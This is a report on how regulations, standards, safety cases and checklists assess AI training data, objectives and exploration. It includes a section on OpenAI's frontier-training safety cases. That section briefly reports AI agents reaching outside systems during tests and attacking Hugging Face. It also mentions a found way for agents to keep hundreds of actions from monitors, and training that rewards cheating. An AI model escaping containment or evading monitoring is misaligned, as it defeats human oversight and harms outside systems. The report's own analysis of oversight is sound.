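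The most important limits are also on physical quantities with known safe values, such as temperature and water pressure. Writing them down was still hard, because facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. One of BCOOLER's constraints combined seven temperatures, measurements and set values using nested minimums and maximums. Such a list would be much harder to write for an AI agent that answers a company's email, where the harm may lie in the meaning of a sentence.

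Cooling also has a dependable fallback. The old controller had run the plant for years, the operators trusted it, and it could take over before the building warmed up much. A self-driving car in the fast lane has no such fallback, because stopping there is dangerous and a distracted passenger can't take the wheel in half a second.

A fallback works well in a cooling plant partly because most mistakes there are reversible. If the water is slightly too warm for ten minutes, the old controller can cool it again with little lasting harm. A bank can also keep its old lending model ready and switch back within minutes, but it will still own the bad loans the new model approved.

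## Which laws and standards now ask the same questions?

A bank that builds its own model to score individual borrowers in the European Union will soon have a legal duty to check the model's data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and Article 10 sets rules for the data of every high-risk system.

Four other documents cover similar topics for particular products, but unlike the Act, none of them creates legal duties by itself. Medical-device regulators have agreed on principles of good machine-learning practice. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for companies that want to use machine learning in aviation. ISO, the international standards organisation, has published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, have also published a report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC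 TR 5469.

| Instrument | Legal force | Objective function | Exploration | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Annex IV: document what the system optimises | Article 60: conditions for tests in the real world | Article 10: quality, representativeness and gaps |
| Good machine-learning practice (2021, revised 2025) | Voluntary principles | Principle 5: the reference answers suit the purpose | None | Principles 3, 4 and 10: representative data, separate test data, monitoring |
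| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Guidance | Objective LM-02: link the loss function to the performance measures | None | The DM series: collect and check data for the intended operating conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary specification | Clause 9: derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's | No clause of its own | Clause 11: data-related considerations |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Information only | Clause 8: reward hacking | Clause 8: safe exploration | Clause 8: data drift and concept drift |

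### The EU AI Act

Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". It must also suit the places, people and circumstances for which the provider intends the system. The provider has to keep track of where the data came from, look for biases and identify gaps.

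Article 10(2)(d) requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure and represent. This duty could have exposed the flaw in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. The developer would have had to write down that patients' costs represent their need for care, and a reviewer could then have asked for evidence.

The Act does not set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in such details, and their delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Article 10 does not explicitly require data to be recent. It mentions updating only as one of the steps in preparing data, and the Act deals with later changes mainly through monitoring after release.

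Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. Providers that break the rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

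These duties would probably not apply to an AI controller for a data centre's cooling. The Act's list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but its recitals describe these as parts the infrastructure can function without, such as fire-alarm controls, whereas a data centre needs cooling to function.

The Act requires much less for objectives. The technical documentation must state "what the system is designed to optimise for", but no article requires anyone to check whether that is the right thing to optimise. Choosing a poor objective could still breach the general duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

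Most exploration falls outside the Act because the rules don't cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The main exception is testing in real-world conditions. For uses on the high-risk list, Article 60 generally requires an approved plan and the informed consent of the people involved. It limits a test to six months, extendable once by another six, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions protect people in a trial, but they don't limit which actions a learning system may try.

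The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. This could cover an agent that escapes during training, but the article sets no specific limits on exploration.

### Medical devices, aircraft and cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and regulators from Canada and the UK published ten principles of good machine-learning practice in October 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) issued a revised version in January 2025. The principles are not legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignored them would probably face difficult questions when it applied for approval.

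Principle 5 matters for the objective as well as the data, because a model learns to reproduce its reference answers. For Epic's first sepsis model, those answers came partly from billing codes. A team that applied the principle would have had to justify using billing codes to identify which patients had sepsis.

US medical device law also has something close to a limit on exploration. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan limits which new versions may reach patients, but not what a system may try between versions.

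EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under Objective LM-02, applicants should explain how the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, relates to the performance measures they care about. This is one of the closest matches to Google's first question. But the paper covers models that finish learning before approval, and EASA has left reinforcement learning for later guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work, as a first step towards adding them to its rules.

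ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for road vehicles, in December 2024. It builds on two older standards, ISO 26262 for faults in electronic systems and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Carmakers can choose to follow ISO/PAS 8800, and customers can require it in a contract. ISO must withdraw specifications of this type or turn them into another kind of standard within six years.

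ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the only one of the five that names safe exploration and reward hacking as problems. As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For the third, they know of no sufficient set of methods.

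### Why data has the most rules

These five documents give the most detail on data duties and the least on limits on exploration. Two checklists for public buyers, a Canadian government directive and a World Economic Forum guide, show a similar pattern. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) groups their technical criteria under seven headings, including one for data checks and one for the design of objectives, but none for exploration. The Canadian directive requires departments to check that data is "relevant, accurate, up-to-date", which is closer to Google's question about the current world than Article 10 is.

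The National Academies report suggests one reason inspectors have to look at training data. Safety engineers check a conventional component against a written specification, but for a learning component, the training examples take the place of that specification. The National Academies want developers to specify how much data each component needs and along which "dimensions of variability" it must vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles.

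Data is also easy to regulate, because a developer can store a dataset and an inspector can examine the same files two years later. Exploration takes place during training, usually before any product exists, and leaves only logs. Few safety-critical products learn by trial and error after release, so regulators have had little reason to write rules for exploration. The National Academies' chapter on engineering is mostly about perception, such as recognising objects in images. It covers reinforcement-learning controllers only in a short warning that they can behave unstably and cause crashes.

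Objectives are harder to regulate than data. An inspector can ask any lender or hospital where its data came from, but whether an objective is appropriate depends on what the system is for and whose interests count. Shen and colleagues cite the prediction of health costs as a case where checking the data alone is not enough.

Limits on what a machine may do are less neglected than the table suggests, because engineers wrote many of them before machine learning arrived. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers identify each hazard, assess its risk and add a safeguard. A speed cap on the coffee robot's arm would be such a safeguard. It would also limit the robot's exploration, though nobody would call it that. Like other fixed limits, these older rules help less with dangers nobody has listed, such as an AI agent finding a network route its developers didn't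 know about.

The question about data has more rules, but it isn't necessarily the one people can answer best. Shen and colleagues note that engineers can measure how often annotators disagree about traffic images, but can't yet say how a given level of disagreement affects a car trained on those images. The National Academies find that nobody can check some assumptions about training data before release, and conclude that current machine-learning components "fall short of safety-critical standards".

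### How a safety case replaces "yes"

A team could produce paperwork that satisfies many of these rules without showing why its system is safe. A safety case is meant to show this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already produce safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants.

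Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Each template contains claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The researchers warn that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. A team using such a claim therefore has to make it more precise and divide it into smaller claims until each can be tested.

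Suppose the office robot mops floors that have electrical sockets set into them, and it passes 10,000 open sockets a year. "Does the training data reflect the real world?" invites a yes. A safety case might instead claim that the mop will touch an open socket less than once a year on average. The argument could rest on two smaller claims:

- The camera's model misses at most 1 open socket in 1,000. As evidence, the team tests it on 3,000 varied photographs of open sockets and finds no misses, which supports the claim at 95% confidence.
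- A metal sensor in front of the mop stops the robot at 99% or more of the sockets that the camera misses. The evidence is 300 trials without a failure.

The expected number of contacts is then at most

$$10{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}=0.1\ \text{a year}$$

This multiplication needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. The 1% applies to sockets the camera has missed. If the team ran its 300 trials on dry floors, it may have tested the wrong cases, because a puddle could dazzle the camera and disturb the sensor at the same time. If the sensor stops the robot at only half of the sockets the camera misses, expected contacts rise to 5 a year.

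Bloomfield and colleagues call such an objection a defeater. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, such as learning that all 3,000 photographs came from one building. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a maintenance log that records three contacts in a month. They recommend looking for defeaters deliberately, for instance by trying to refute the claim in a written counter-case.

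That advice addresses a common criticism. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the objection that a team told to build "an argument for safety" may look for reasons to believe what it already wants to believe. In the same discussion, Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. His example is a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. A team would be more likely to notice such a fault if it had to write down how many tests support each claim.

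### The York method, stage by stage

The best-known guide to writing this kind of argument for machine learning comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Each stage produces evidence and a part of the safety case. For the socket detector, the stages would look like this:

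1. *Scoping.* The team describes the robot, the buildings and the detector's job. It takes its safety requirement from an analysis of the whole robot, which is how it knows that the metal sensor will catch some of the detector's mistakes.
2. *Safety requirements.* The team turns this into requirements for the model. One is for performance, such as missing no more than 1 open socket in 1,000. Another is for robustness, such as meeting that rate under every kind of office lighting.
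3. *Data management.* The team writes requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, and records how it did so.
4. *Model learning.* The team trains the model, tests it on the internal set and records why it chose this design over others.
5. *Verification.* The team checks the finished model against the safety requirements, using the verification data, which the developers have not seen.
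6. *Deployment.* The team installs the model in the robot, tests the two together, and plans how to detect and handle the model's mistakes in use.

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the model misses sockets under blue light at stage 5, the team may have to return to stage 3 for more photographs, or to stage 2 to exclude rooms with blue light.

AMLAS covers Google's question about data most fully, devoting a whole stage to it. Stage 2 covers part of the question about objectives, because a model that minimises its average error can still fail a requirement about open sockets. No stage covers exploration, because the method was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples.

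York researchers Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) have since adapted it as AMLAS-RL. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, they apply the method to a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. They argue that safe-learning methods, which add constraints to training, don't by themselves give systematic assurance over the whole life of a system. The data stage is probably the hardest to transfer, because the vehicle creates its data as it explores. The team can't list all the photographs to collect, so it has to examine the simulator, the reward and the limits on the vehicle's actions. The single example shows how the method works, but it is too little evidence that regulators or companies would accept the resulting safety case.

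The original method has spread beyond York. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds health care considerations to each stage. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, York's eight-stage SACE guidance sits above AMLAS and covers the whole system in its environment. This division suits the robot, because work on the detector could not reveal that a puddle disturbs the metal sensor.

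### Safety cases before frontier training

A traditional safety case covers a system about to enter service. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a wider definition that covers both training and deployment. The wider definition matters because agents can reach outside systems during tests, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in July 2026.

On 28 September 2026, during its pause in frontier training, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

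The guidelines for the documents cover three layers of protection:

- *Alignment training* is about what the model learns to want. Developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, and automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions.
- *Containment* covers the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and any service the model could reach. Developers should repeatedly attack all of these to find weaknesses.
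- *Monitoring* should detect known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

卜 describes the internal checks in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. The dissent report serves the same purpose as the counter-case that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend, and making it compulsory is a good precaution against wishful thinking.

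OpenAI's proposed guidelines emphasize exploration and objectives over representative data, the reverse of the laws and standards. They limit exploration through containment and improve the objective by repairing tasks that reward cheating. Their data reviews mainly check for flawed tasks, not unrepresentative data. This emphasis is understandable because the recent incidents involved agents that went somewhere they shouldn't have. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

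OpenAI has since put at least part of this into practice. On 18 November it announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage of release. Any research task where a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the original proposal would be enough, but thought full implementation would put the company "miles ahead of where we are today". Most of the evidence that OpenAI is following the new process still comes from the company itself.

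### Who should check the answers?

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends safety cases for both industry self-regulation and government regulation, so adopting them leaves open who should judge them. Google's white paper favoured self-assessment for most systems, with exceptions such as medical devices. The EU makes a similar division. A credit-scoring provider assesses its own system under the AI Act, while many medical devices with AI need approval from an outside body. But the Act's duties are binding, and authorities can demand the documents and impose fines.

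The best argument for self-assessment is that developers already have the data, the logs and the people who understand the model, while an outsider may need months to learn what they know. Governments may also lack the staff to assess models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that industry insiders worry the US government's testing centre has too little expertise and money to examine frontier models properly. Meta holds that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

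The main objection is that the people who judge the system may also have a release date to meet. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to the employees' account in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously. Giving several people a veto would offer less protection than it appears to if they all faced the same deadline.

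Outsiders have also found faults that developers missed or did not publish. Independent researchers showed that the health-care algorithm used cost and that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

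The National Academies recommend something in between. The team that verifies a system should be separate from the one that builds it, and should write its own data requirements and collect its own data. If several teams write requirements independently and largely agree, that suggests the requirements are sound. This independence reduces the risk that a shared blind spot affects both the model and its test. But both teams still work for the same company, so separating them does less to protect against pressure to meet a release date.

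Outside assessments vary greatly in independence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

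In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but concludes that those terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo is allowed to say when a redaction affects its conclusions, which is a valuable protection, but readers will still have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see.

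Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body that could make such checks more uniform. It would support third-party tests before release and accredit auditors, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Critics worry that it could shut out competitors, especially developers of open-source models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

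Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, as the model for the new body. FINRA is also private, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and most brokers have to join. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the AI companies plan to start without government oversight and had not settled the membership rules by late September.

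In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Its latest proposal is that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reported in December that OpenAI would base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

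## Do checklists change what engineers do?

A law can require a team to answer a question, but the answer protects people only if it changes what the team builds or releases. The best evidence that a checklist can change what a team does, and so protect people, comes from surgery, where researchers can count deaths before and after a hospital adopts one. The evidence on machine-learning teams is much more limited and is mostly what people say about their own work.

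### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) tested a 19-item checklist based on World Health Organization guidelines. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are things somebody in the room can see or already knows. For example, the team confirms that the blood-oxygen monitor is on the patient and working, that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that the sponge count is complete. Everyone also gives their name and role.

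The eight hospitals were in places as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals began using the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, until they left hospital or for 30 days.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Patients with a major complication, including death | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Patients with an infected surgical wound | 6.2% | 3.4% |
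| Patients for whom staff took all six measured safety steps | 34.2% | 56.7% |

One hospital in a lower-income country accounts for much of the change. Its staff gave antibiotics correctly to 96% of patients, up from 30%, and its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. But the combined complication rate at the other seven hospitals also fell, from about 10% to 7%.

The six safety steps can't fully explain the improvement. One hospital in a high-income country took all six for 94% of its patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped there, though the researchers could not measure how often staff held them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but staff could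 know about the study either way, so this doesn't rule the effect out.

The hospitals also received much more than the checklist. Each had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each leader what weaknesses the hospital's earlier data had shown, and helped train staff with a video, a teleconference and a visit. Three hospitals had to change where patients received their antibiotics.

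### The same idea across Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals.

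The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, but with 101 hospitals and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five such results.

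The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The odds of death after hospitals adopted it were 0.91 times the earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist could therefore have cut the odds by a fifth, which would save many lives across a province, or it could have had no effect. It very probably did not produce the cut of nearly half that the results from the eight hospitals would suggest.

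### Why the results differ

One explanation is that staff in Ontario completed the form without doing the work properly. After June 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that fully completed its mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell only for patients whose checklist was complete. This is limited support for the explanation, because staff may skip a checklist when a patient needs emergency surgery. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the pattern.

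Training may also matter. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Except for the eight-hospital study, the studies that had found a large benefit either added extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that followed the patient until discharge.

The original result may also have overstated the checklist's effect. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of everything else that changed, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. Urbach and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that no randomised trial had shown the checklist to be effective, even though researchers could have assigned whole hospitals at random.

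The two studies' results on deaths conflict less than their headline figures suggest. In the four high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but this change, like the one in Ontario, was not significant. The results on complications are harder to reconcile, since complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in those four hospitals and hardly at all in Ontario. This may be partly because Ontario's figures came from administrative records, which are less reliable for complications than following each patient.

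The most likely explanation is that a checklist helps when it changes how a team works, and that requiring hospitals to report its use doesn't guarantee such a change. The reported rate of use is an imperfect proxy, because a hospital could raise it to 100% by ticking every box even if staff in the operating room talked to each other no more than before.

### Fairness checklists in companies

In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with people who build AI systems for companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and similar research. It reports that, at the time, some developers discovered biases only "by happenstance", and fairness checklists were rarely part of daily work.

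Practitioners in these studies feared that without enough time and staff, such efforts would turn into a "check-the-box" exercise. They were more likely to find a checklist useful if it took little effort, fitted the way they already worked and suited their field, such as health care or lending. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) cites Madaio and colleagues for the further danger that people who complete a checklist may believe they have met the ethical requirement behind it.

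In a 2024 study, also led by Madaio, data scientists and product managers adapted fairness checklist items to their own projects and built them into their existing tools. This is modestly encouraging because it suggests that teams will use a checklist they can change, but it doesn't show that their systems became fairer.

### What 3,214 completed checklists show

EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, published the checklists for all papers accepted in 2025. Authors had to answer yes, no or "not applicable" to 23 questions on topics such as data, experiments, ethics and risks. Five are general questions, and the other 18 are follow-ups. Authors who answered yes to a general question had to explain any "no" to its follow-ups.

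Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of all 3,214 papers. The conference has a main track and a second track, Findings, for papers with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive tests.

| | Main track (1,809 papers) | Findings (1,405 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| "No" answers with a brief or empty explanation | 44.9% | 44.6% |
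| Papers with at least one contradiction | 15.5% | 18.1% |

An example of a contradiction is a team that says it used no data, code or models, and then says it documented them. (The paper's abstract gives 6% for contradictions, but its detailed count for the main track is 281 papers out of 1,809, which is 15.5%.)

Jinnath and Zhao treated any explanation of ten words or fewer as inadequate, so the figures for poor explanations need some care. "No licence applies because we release nothing" has seven words but could be a good answer, and a long answer can be worthless. In the main track, 213 of the 2,074 explanations (about 10%) were empty. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness because they don't depend on anyone's view of what makes a good explanation.

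Authors seem to have taken particularly little care over risks. When they answered "no" to whether they had discussed potential risks, they left the explanation empty in 17.1% of cases, the highest share for any question. The share was 3.1% for a question about their use of AI assistants.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form switch off the follow-up questions after a "no", reject empty explanations and set a minimum word count. Rejecting empty explanations would be easy and sensible. Switching off follow-ups would prevent every contradiction of this kind, but it wouldn't make anyone more careful, and it would hide a useful sign of carelessness. A minimum word count would probably do more to lengthen answers than to improve them.

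This is limited evidence about product engineering, but it shows how skilled, busy people treat a form when a blank answer has no obvious consequence, and engineers are probably similar. It doesn't show whether the checklist improved the research, because there is no comparison with similar papers written without one. Authors also complete the checklist when they submit a paper, after they have made most of the decisions it covers.

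It also cannot show how people would answer if a "no" could delay a product. The prospect of delay might make them more careful or more willing to say yes. Even researchers have some reason to prefer a yes. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may simply do more of what the checklist covers, but an author could easily conclude that answering yes improves the chance of acceptance.

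### Time, incentives and authority

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle the safety, fairness and other social effects of AI. Researchers interviewed practitioners in 106 of the studies and ran a controlled experiment in only two. The review therefore provides much more evidence about how people experience this work than about what it achieves. All nine reviewers had published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research. Few of the studies cover generative AI, so the findings may not apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

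The review does report progress. Before about 2022, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had often did so after a public complaint. More recent studies describe regular testing, specialist staff and, in some companies, mandatory checklists and internal audits. Good documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets, which gives them a reason to keep doing this tedious work.

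More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. People who test for fairness or privacy often have to fit into a product team's schedule, so they have time only for a superficial check. Managers often object when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees avoid the work because other projects offer more resources. Startups have even fewer resources for it, since many are struggling to survive.

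Regulation can change these incentives. Practitioners told researchers that they use laws, including ones not yet in force, to persuade managers to pay for the work. Customers who want explanations of a model's decisions have a similar effect. Appeals to long-term profit and reputation are also common, but practitioners said these were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

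Authority is a separate problem. Researchers have proposed review boards modelled on the ethics boards that approve medical research, but few companies have them, and they often lack clear authority or resources. Deng and colleagues recommend building the checks into existing steps, such as product reviews and launch gates (points at which a product can't go ahead without approval), and making named people responsible for the results. This advice is sensible, but it is based on practitioners' reports, and nobody has tested it as thoroughly as the surgical checklist.

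### Four objections to checklists

The most common objection to checklists is that they encourage box-ticking. Ontario's reported rates and the EMNLP contradictions support this objection, as does older research on American employment law, which Deng and colleagues cite. That research found that vague rules against discrimination led firms to set up formal procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of diligence even where little else had changed.

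Prégent and Grinbaum reply that people should discuss a checklist instead of filling it in. In their training sessions, groups of up to seven spend 90 minutes on a realistic case, using an ethics checklist to find problems, decide which are most serious, and choose how to deal with them. The surgical checklist works similarly because the team has to speak. This is plausible, but discussion takes the time that practitioners say they don't have. A short list with a real discussion of each item is therefore likely to be better than a long one.

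Critics also worry about false reassurance, since a team that has answered every question may stop looking for dangers the list omits. Prégent and Grinbaum deliberately leave their checklist incomplete and expect users to add to it. A team can encourage this with a final item that requires each person to name one danger the list doesn't cover. This won't catch every danger, but a team without a checklist can also be overconfident, and it leaves no record for others to question.

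Some checklist questions are so general that any project can pass them. Zhou and Chen (2025) complain in *E-LENS* that ethics checklists consist mostly of simple yes-or-no questions and give developers little guidance on what to do next. More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed make a similar point about other tools and guidelines. The objection applies strongly to Google's three questions, which set no threshold for a passing answer.

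The best defence of a general question is that it can serve as a heading for specific ones, as in the written answers for the cooling system. "Is the patient ready for surgery?" would be as vague as anything in Box 7, but the surgical checklist breaks it down into items such as whether someone has marked the place to cut. Engineers can do the same for each product, but then most of the benefit comes from items they have to write themselves.

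The hardest objection to answer is that checklists direct attention to components, while many accidents arise from how a whole organisation works. Uber's fatal crash, which happened during a poorly supervised test drive, is one example. The problem is worse with modern AI because several companies may contribute to one product. The developer of a general-purpose model may never see how customers use it, and the company that sells the final product may know little about how the model was designed.

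Zhou and Chen recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from the whole system. A team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous situations that could lead to them. It then looks for instructions or actions that could create those situations, asks why these might occur, and sets limits to prevent them.

For the office robot, one loss would be a visitor breaking a hip, and the hazard would be a wet floor with people walking on it. The robot could create that hazard by mopping the lobby at 7 pm, on a schedule set by a cleaning manager who hadn't been told that another department had booked the lobby for a party. The visitor could still fall even if the robot's objective, the limits on its actions and its training data were all excellent.

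A checklist can include items about people, such as the step in the surgical checklist where everyone gives their name and role. Once someone has done the analysis and found the problem with the lobby, "Has the cleaning manager seen tonight's bookings?" is a good item. But a team that only works through Google's three questions would probably never write it. The objection is right about these questions, but it doesn't show that checklists are useless once a team knows what to put on them.

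### What makes an item usable

Atul Gawande, who worked on the eight-hospital study, said that checklists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world", according to Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*. Google's questions are certainly short. A team would have to supply the rest, and here is how it might do so for the coffee robot's exploration space, with invented numbers:

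| | Empty item | Usable item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the exploration space been sufficiently constrained? | Did the arm stay below 0.5 metres per second in all 1,000 test deliveries? |
| When | On a form in the week of the launch | Before the robot first works near customers, and after any change to the arm or its software |
| Who answers | The product manager | The engineer who ran the tests, with a colleague from outside the project |
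| Evidence | A tick | The speed log, and a video of the emergency stop working |
| Who can stop the release | Nobody in particular | The outside colleague, until the engineer fixes the fault and repeats the test |

Answering a checklist is most useful just before a step that is hard to undo. Surgical teams stop before the first cut, when they can still correct a mistake about which knee to operate on. EMNLP authors answer theirs after they have done the research. Deng and colleagues describe leaving the work until just before release, or even later, as a common way for it to fail. For a learning system, hard-to-undo steps include collecting the data and letting the system act in the real world for the first time.

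The person who answers a checklist question has to understand it. In one study in the review, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then used a selection of them to claim that a model was fair. They could truthfully have ticked a box labelled "We have measured fairness". A second person from outside the project makes such mistakes easier to catch, if they also know what the measures mean.

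Another person should be able to check the evidence quickly. A nurse can see whether the oxygen monitor is working, but an EMNLP reviewer often has to search several sections of a paper to check a single answer. One checklist contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections, and a reviewer with a deadline is unlikely to follow them all.

The main evidence for giving someone the power to stop a release comes from the interviews, in which people described finding problems and then meeting resistance from managers. Another reason is that a team has little incentive to spend a day investigating a checklist question if the launch will go ahead whatever they find. A cautious reviewer with this power may delay a safe product, but a company can limit this by agreeing in advance which results justify a delay.

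### Has anyone tested Google's three questions?

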